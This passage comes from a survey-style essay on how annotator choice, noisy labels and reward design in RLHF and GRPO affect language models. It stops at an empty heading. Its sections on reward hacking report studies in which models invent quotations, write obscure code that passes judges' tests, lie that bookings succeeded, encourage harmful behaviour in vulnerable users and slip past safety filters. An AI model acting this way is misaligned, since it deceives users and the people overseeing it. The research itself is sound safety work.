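GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher, or about 5 percentage points, than training on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's ratings did.

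These differences don't show that one group teaches better. Conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so the models that scored higher had learned from the stricter raters. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, although its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of teachers can change a model, but the design has weaknesses. Each participant rated only five pairs, and the groups may have differed in age or country as well as in the trait under study. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their toxicity ratings scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so a person's group is a poor guide to their preferences.

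### Words that annotators may favour

Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether human feedback is responsible. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before post-training and one after, and had each version continue the text. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and forms of "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Post-training probably caused the change, but it includes demonstrations and safety training as well as human feedback, so this comparison can't show that human feedback was responsible.

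Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them from Africa and all from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators. Participants chose between two versions of the same abstract, one of which had more of the words that post-training had made common. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people preferred the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

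By the odds formula, training at β = 10 would turn even this small preference into a rate of 72 percent. But the preference may be due to chance. The test that found it significant treats all ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for repeated ratings by the same person and gives the same estimate, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent, which is not significant by the usual standard. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant because they compare it with zero instead of 50 percent.

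The experiment also has no comparison group from richer countries, so it can't show that annotators in the Global South like these words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect or hurried reading explains the preference. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because they associated the word with AI.

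Evidence from Mandarin suggests that post-training doesn't always produce such habits. According to *Not X, but When* (2026), commercial models use one contrastive construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Twelve open models, some of which had gone through DPO, used it at most 1.41 times. The commercial models' habit may come from private training data. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes a similar habit, denying one description to assert another, to annotators' rankings. The paper describes this as an inference, since its measurements don't compare models before and after preference training.

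### Opinions, politics and the influence of pretraining

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in American surveys. For each survey question, Elle converted the rewards for the possible answers into a distribution and measured how far it was from each group's answers. The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but their rankings of which groups they matched best were mostly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

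This resemblance doesn't show that such people trained the models. A reward model that scores every option about equally produces a nearly flat distribution, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members are divided.

Many studies have found that leading models lean left politically, though the lean varies by topic, according to *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). Left-leaning annotators are one possible cause, but older experiments suggest that they can't be the only one. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained small reward models on four collections of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The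 left-leaning statements had a higher average reward in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, though right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The datasets recorded what was true rather than what raters liked, so a one-sided pool of annotators is unlikely to explain the models' left lean. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned superficial word patterns common to true and left-leaning statements. Such patterns could explain the lean for one dataset, but they found little support for this in the other three, and the cause remains unknown.

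The slant may come from pretraining text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in four pretraining datasets. In OLMo 3's post-training data, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the correlation between the models' stances and those in their training data averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already above 0.9 before post-training.

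Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations don't establish a cause. All the datasets leaned the same way on each issue, so a model's stance would correlate with nearly any of them, including those it wasn't trained on. We therefore can't tell from the correlations which stage of training produced the slant.

A more direct test is to train different starting models on the same feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma using identical comparisons. They had each one score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma-based ones did so for words about love and relationships.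 The original models differed in the same way before any preference training.

The gap narrowed as the reward models learned from more comparisons, but it was still there after 77,000. Removing most of it took about 100,000. In an exploratory test with a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, the gap remained after 100,000. Annotators can therefore change the values a reward model starts with, but a small set of comparisons may leave much of the original slant in place.

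Demonstrations can also matter more than comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on contested topics during post-training. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Another language model wrote the replies in WildChat, so this neutrality did not come directly from annotators.

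Preference training generally changed stances less, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed similar values, but one method made a supportive stance on climate change 27 points more likely. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers clearly differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

A skew in a finished model is therefore weak evidence about who taught it. Ali and colleagues show that changing the annotators can shift a model by a few percentage points, but none of these studies traces a commercial model's political slant to its annotators.

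### Whether to preserve disagreement

If annotators disagree because their needs or values differ, a majority vote discards information about some of the people the model will serve. Ali and colleagues tested five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much each changed toxicity relative to the untrained models, so a more negative number is better.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
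|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the pairs, so the unanimity rule discarded most of the data, which may explain its poor result. Having fewer labels can't fully explain why majority voting did worse than keeping every rating, because averaging also leaves one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all. If two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority vote.

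Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both can favour a helpful but dangerous answer. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. One version of the new model reduced this to 13 percent by judging each answer by the low end of its range, where strong objections show up. Its accuracy at predicting which answer people found more helpful fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Judging by the middle of the range instead raised the harmful choices to 32 percent, so recording the disagreement helped only when the researchers also gave the objections extra weight.

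The argument for reducing disagreement is that some of it has nothing to do with values. Ghafouri and colleagues point to annotators who have no real view and to others who understand the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for this problem, and would keep disagreement as information only where people hold genuine preferences.

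Some researchers treat all conflicting feedback as random error. Páez Franco's bachelor's thesis, *The Human Factor* (2024), randomly reversed simulated preferences while training programs on simple control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. Reversing a quarter of the preferences significantly worsened the landings. But random reversals don't represent a group with needs of its own, so this kind of simulation can't show whether training neglects a minority.

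Votes for Sydney as the capital of Australia are mistakes, so there is no reason to preserve them. But when a student asks how to pay for university, merging everyone's preferences into one score could hide the most valuable advice. The chatbot could instead ask about the student's family income before answering, and then give the answer that most helps students in that group.

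## How models learn to convince mistaken judges

The errors described so far start with teachers who believe something false or prefer a misleading answer. Reinforcement learning can also produce errors that did not start with a teacher. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens the ones the judge approves, so the model gradually finds the kinds of wrong answer that the judge fails to catch. The judge may be an annotator, a user, a reward model or another language model. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reward goes up while the model gets worse at what the reward is supposed to measure.

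For example, an annotator who has no idea what Australia's capital is may approve a paragraph that says it is Sydney, because the paragraph quotes an invented clause of the constitution.

### When looking right pays as well as being right

Suppose a judge gives an answer a reward of 1 if they notice no mistake in it and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often a hypothetical starting model gives each kind of answer.

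| Answer | Reward | Share on an easy task | Share on a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and looks right | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Right but looks wrong | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong and looks wrong | 0 | 25% | 60% |
| Wrong but looks right | 1 | 5% | 20% |

Very strong training removes unrewarded answers and keeps the others in their original proportions. On the easy task, accuracy rises from 70 to 92 percent, so the judge's approval is a fairly good guide to accuracy. On the hard task, approval rises from 30 to 100 percent, but accuracy only from 20 to 33 percent. Harder tasks widen the gap between approval and accuracy because the model finds fewer right answers and the judge misses more mistakes. If the judge approved wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, training would lower accuracy.

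Training can make a convincing kind of wrong answer common even if it is very rare at first. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of this kind and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn nothing. Training multiplies the odds of this kind of answer by exp(β), where a larger β means training favors reward more strongly. At β = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, which raises these answers' share of the output from 0.1 percent to about 96 percent.

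Some evidence suggests that difficulty encourages shortcuts. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites an audit by Ren and colleagues of how models solve science and mathematics problems. Invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and then checking that it fits, rose from 2.2 percent on easy problems to 37.4 percent on the hardest. These shortcuts led to correct answers, so the audit shows only that models take them more often when it is harder to succeed honestly.

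### Testing the effect on human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model better at fooling people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

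The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters against stand-ins for human judgment. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, judges checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and this reward agreed with their verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with each other.

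The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The judges assessed answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
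| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved more answers after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. False approvals rose by 24 points on the reading task with the task-specific reward model and by 18 points on programming. With that reward model, the judges' error rate was above 50 percent after training, worse than random guessing.

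Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for output that was actually correct. Accuracy rose and false approvals increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm.

### Invented evidence and code that passes the judge's tests

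On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but it did so more convincingly after. For one question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended it by defending the other, which made the argument easy to reject. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler.

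In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first test. The trained model had never seen those tests in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed the judge's tests and the original model's did not, although the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent.

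The trained model's incorrect code was also harder to read. It had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make a program easier to follow. Judges who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the model had become good at passing.

The time limit may have made the judges easier to fool. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but the judges had only three. Wen and colleagues reply that they followed earlier studies, and that people who rate chatbots online often spend only about a minute. Paid annotators also report having too little time to check long answers. But the researchers did not test judges with more time or different levels of skill, so the size of the effect they measured applies only to hurried judges.

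### The dispute over missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection about the training itself. They inspected the original code and found that the reward models for the reading task were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the passage.

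The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had almost no way to find right answers except by guessing, so the main thing it could still learn was how to make a guess look right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model but without human judges. With the original set-up, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

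They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but another of their experiments doesn't support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new prompts must also have helped stop the decline.

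According to the critique, the original researchers defended the missing information as part of a realistic design, since human judges often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned the missing information, and that a developer would normally treat such gaps as bugs. This objection is strong because the paper presented its training as a standard RLHF procedure. The judges still made real mistakes, so the study shows that a model can learn to fool people when neither it nor its reward model can check the facts, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run training.

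The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Larger models and more sceptical judges

Newer work has found reward hacking when the judge can see the whole problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

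Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73 percent, then declined while the reward kept rising. Over the same period, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. At first the model gained approval by solving more problems, but later it did so by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Reward hacking was faster with a still weaker judge and slower with an added critic that pointed out flaws. Without an answer key, a developer would have trouble telling when to stop training. The experiment shows that this behavior isn't limited to small, old models, but the judge was a program, so it doesn't show how easily people would be fooled.

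A judge who is harder to convince can also lead a model to make things up. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models with 4 and 8 billion parameters play prosecutors in historical London trials. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction.

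When the 4-billion-parameter model trained against a stubborn juror, who began with a 10 percent belief in conviction, its invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. By then, it used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73 percent of games when it had trained against a neutral juror. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't favour them over false ones. Ordinary RLHF doesn't reward persuasion so directly, so we can learn little from these figures about how often a normal assistant would invent evidence.

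Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. Naboulsi asked open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters 900 questions and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent afterwards. A simple preference model that scored only the surface features of citations, not whether they existed, ranked the post-trained output higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. However, a model might also invent sources because it has learned to do what users ask, and Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking as the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

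### Training on users' approval

Users can be easier to exploit than annotators because they reveal things about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings in four kinds of conversation:

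- A user with a problem such as drug use wants encouragement to continue.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks political questions whose wording reveals their views.

The starting model had already been safety-trained and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use, lie that bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

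In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated shop, where the assistant had information about the products but the customer could see only the prices. They tested Llama 3 before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature 20.9 percent of the time before RLHF and 84.5 percent afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

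Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable. In the conversations about personal problems, most simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, while a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The background text for the minority suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group was 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background text did not describe the exploitable users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

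Even when 98 percent of users are careful, their ratings can't prevent a model from learning to give harmful encouragement to the other 2 percent. The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, and here the prompt contains clues about the user, so training can favour a different answer for each kind of user. Without those clues, the model would have to give both groups the same advice, and the majority's ratings would count against harmful encouragement. A small share of users can also provide plenty of examples, since 2 percent of a million rated conversations is 20,000.

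### Countermeasures that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. None of the several versions of this filter they tried worked well across all four tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to recognise this subtler behaviour as harmful.

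In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter flagged most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned to produce them. It trained only on borderline answers that passed the filter, then went on to give worse ones. Removing every clearly harmful example is therefore not enough if the remaining ratings still reward answers that lean towards harm.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Asking the model to reason before answering almost never helped either. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

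### How realistic the simulated users are

No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the smoking task was unrealistic. Their main defence is that the effect requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers. Real users might do this because they enjoy having their views confirmed, because the harm appears only later, or because they can't see what the chatbot did. The researchers add that repeatedly training a model on real users in these situations would be expensive and possibly unethical.

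This defence makes the basic risk plausible, but it doesn't establish 2 percent as a threshold for real products. The simulated minority rated fairly consistently and had distinctive backgrounds, whereas real users' ratings would be noisier and the clues less clear.

Williams and colleagues also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. That support is weaker now that Carroll, a joint first author of their user feedback paper, has helped write the critique of that study. Carroll and the other critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

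Models are less able to target paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators lose much of this protection when they write the prompts themselves, as in Anthropic's early RLHF work, because their messages can reveal what each of them is likely to approve.

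## What wrong labels cost: measured effects

Researchers usually measure the harm from wrong labels by taking a dataset they treat as correct, corrupting a known share of it, and training a model on each version. When the data consists of comparisons, they swap the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. When training uses an answer key, they replace some stored answers or reverse some rewards. Results range from almost no harm to models that perform worse than before training, largely because the experiments used different kinds of error and different measures.

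### Flipped comparisons

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. Because human labels contain errors, they treated the choices of a larger model, itself trained on human comparisons, as correct. T5-Large wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the larger model chose the better answer in each of four pairs. The researchers corrupted some of these choices and trained T5-Large on the result with DPO. They then measured how often the larger model rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means that training brought no improvement.

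Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat at 45 percent noise, but at 50 percent the win rate fell below one half.

The losses may accelerate because random flips leave 1 − 2ε of the majority's lead, as in the earlier formula. Raising the noise from 10 to 20 percent removes a quarter of the remaining lead, while raising it from 40 to 50 percent removes all of it.

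Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: random label flips, flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and flips caused by adding random amounts to each answer's score. They concluded that the noise rate matters rather than the type, because all three did similar harm at the same rate. But none of the three pushed the labels in a common direction, as annotators would if they all favoured the longer answer, so the conclusion covers only types of random error.

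A later experiment found much smaller losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* reports these win rates for ordinary DPO, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The newer experiment stopped at 40 percent noise, where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses. It also had GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with a fixed reference answer rather than one from the starting model. If a model already beat the reference answer 75 percent of the time before DPO, losing all of DPO's benefit would lower its win rate only to 75 percent. A fall from 84.5 to 79.6 percent could then mean it had lost about half the benefit.

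The newer experiment also treated the datasets' existing labels as correct, although HH-RLHF is one of the public datasets with a high estimated noise rate. If 20 percent of its labels were already wrong, flipping 40 percent at random would raise the noise rate from 20 to 44 percent, not from 0 to 40. The starting figure of 84.5 percent would then already reflect some of the damage from wrong labels.

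The models and training also differed. Llama had already gone through post-training, so it depended less on these comparisons for its basic abilities. The newer experiment also optimised more strongly for the preferred answers (β = 10 in the notation used here, compared with β = 2 for Gao and colleagues), which may have partly offset the flipped labels. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

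How well a model tolerates flipped labels also depends on how it is trained. In another test in the same paper, a small image model trained on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to pick the larger digit in each pair. With the standard training objective, flipping 40 percent of the labels cut its accuracy from 89.8 to 58.3 percent. The image model went through its data a hundred times and the language model only once, so the image model had far more opportunity to memorise individual wrong labels.

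### When wrong answer keys seemed to work

Most recent experiments on answer keys use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of 16 answers match the key, those 4 become more probable and the other 12 less probable. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

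In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. For the wrong answer keys, they used the model's own most common answer to each training question, keeping only the questions where that answer was marked wrong. The model initially solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

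| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues argued that training brought out abilities the model already had, not that wrong answer keys taught it mathematics. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. Even rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share of answers containing code above 90 percent. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4 percent without training.

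They suggested two further explanations for the effect of the wrong keys. Many wrong answers were close to the true ones, so rewarding them also rewarded mostly sound reasoning. Matching any key also requires a model to finish its solution and state a clear answer, which is a useful habit in itself.

False rewards mostly did not improve Llama and OLMo 2 models. False and weak rewards also had little effect on the Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME, changing it by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the 2025 contest was held after the models' training data ended.

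Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested the false rewards and attributed the unreliable results to test problems in the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards activate memorised shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

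### Many of the wrong answers were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong ones. In a first sample of 20, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in another form.

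They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and combined a checking program, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection to find supposedly wrong answers that matched a valid one. This removed 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers and left 12,769 problems. In a final manual check of 100 cases, they found no mistakes by the judge.

The same Qwen model, trained on the remaining wrong answers, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers. It scored 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, both math competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

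Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but the model trained on truly wrong answers still beat the starting model on single attempts. The MATH-500 gap between models trained on true and wrong keys was 5.0 points in the original experiment and 9.0 in theirs, so the hidden correct answers may account for about 4 points. This estimate is rough because it compares separate training runs. Their criticism doesn't affect the coin-flip result, since a coin flip doesn't use an answer key.

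Zhu and Kang found stronger evidence of harm when they gave the model several attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. By this measure, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the starting model. Training had made it more likely to repeat its usual answers instead of finding alternatives. The wrong answer keys were the model's own common mistakes, so it could earn rewards without learning anything new. Its average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct keys.

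A random answer key did more damage. Zhu and Kang replaced the true answers with unrelated ones, such as a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model's accuracy fell by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level. A random key rewards the model for guessing one specific wrong answer, whereas coin-flip rewards favour no particular answer.

Accuracy fell less when only some of the keys were wrong. Averaged over five tests, it fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend is clear, but chance could explain part of the 1.5-point loss because some of the tests are small.

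### Algorithms that did not repair the damage

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong. Some correct biases in the training updates, some skip questions on which every answer got the same reward, and some change the limits on how far a single update can move the model. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

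One of the five, policy gradient with forward correction, was designed for noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. It still failed, probably because it assumes that errors affect correct answers at random, whereas a wrong answer key causes the same error every time the model attempts the question.

### Errors that people made

Artificially wrong answers may not resemble the mistakes people make, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a public dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. Each item pairs a question, such as a request for a company's largest customers, with a query that should retrieve the answer. One researcher proposed corrections to a sample of 600 items and another checked them. They found that 372 (62 percent) needed correction.

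Training five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original items instead of the corrected ones lowered their accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test set also had errors, so accuracy was measured on a version in which the data company Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 items. Forward correction again gave no consistent improvement.

This is better evidence about human error than the mathematics experiments, and it shows that the problem also affects larger models. But it covers only one kind of task, and the models went through the same 600 items ten times, so they may have learned individual errors more thoroughly than they would from a larger dataset.

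### How much noise is too much?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a noisy checker still improves a model. Their analysis depends on a single number:

J = TPR − FPR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A checker that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If an otherwise always correct checker reverses each verdict with probability ε, its J is 1 − 2ε. Random flips shrink a majority's lead in comparisons by the same factor.

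Let w be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their analysis, GRPO changes w over time at this rate:

dw/dt = −η · (J/s) · w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is positive, w shrinks toward zero and noise only slows training, which takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. When J is zero, the model learns nothing on average, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The model must also answer correctly at least occasionally, or there are no correct answers to reinforce.

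Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems. However, slower learning still lowers accuracy if training stops on schedule. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved about 15 or 16 percent of problems at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 percent with a clean checker. False acceptances did slightly more damage than false rejections at the same J.

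More training can't always close that gap. If developers penalise the model for departing from its starting behaviour, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(β · J). If the model starts out right half the time, β = 5 raises its accuracy to 99 percent with a perfect checker (J = 1), but only to 88 percent when J is 0.4.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without noise, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed. The formula predicts slower learning in both cases. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how well models in general tolerate noise.

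### Why an average noise rate can mislead

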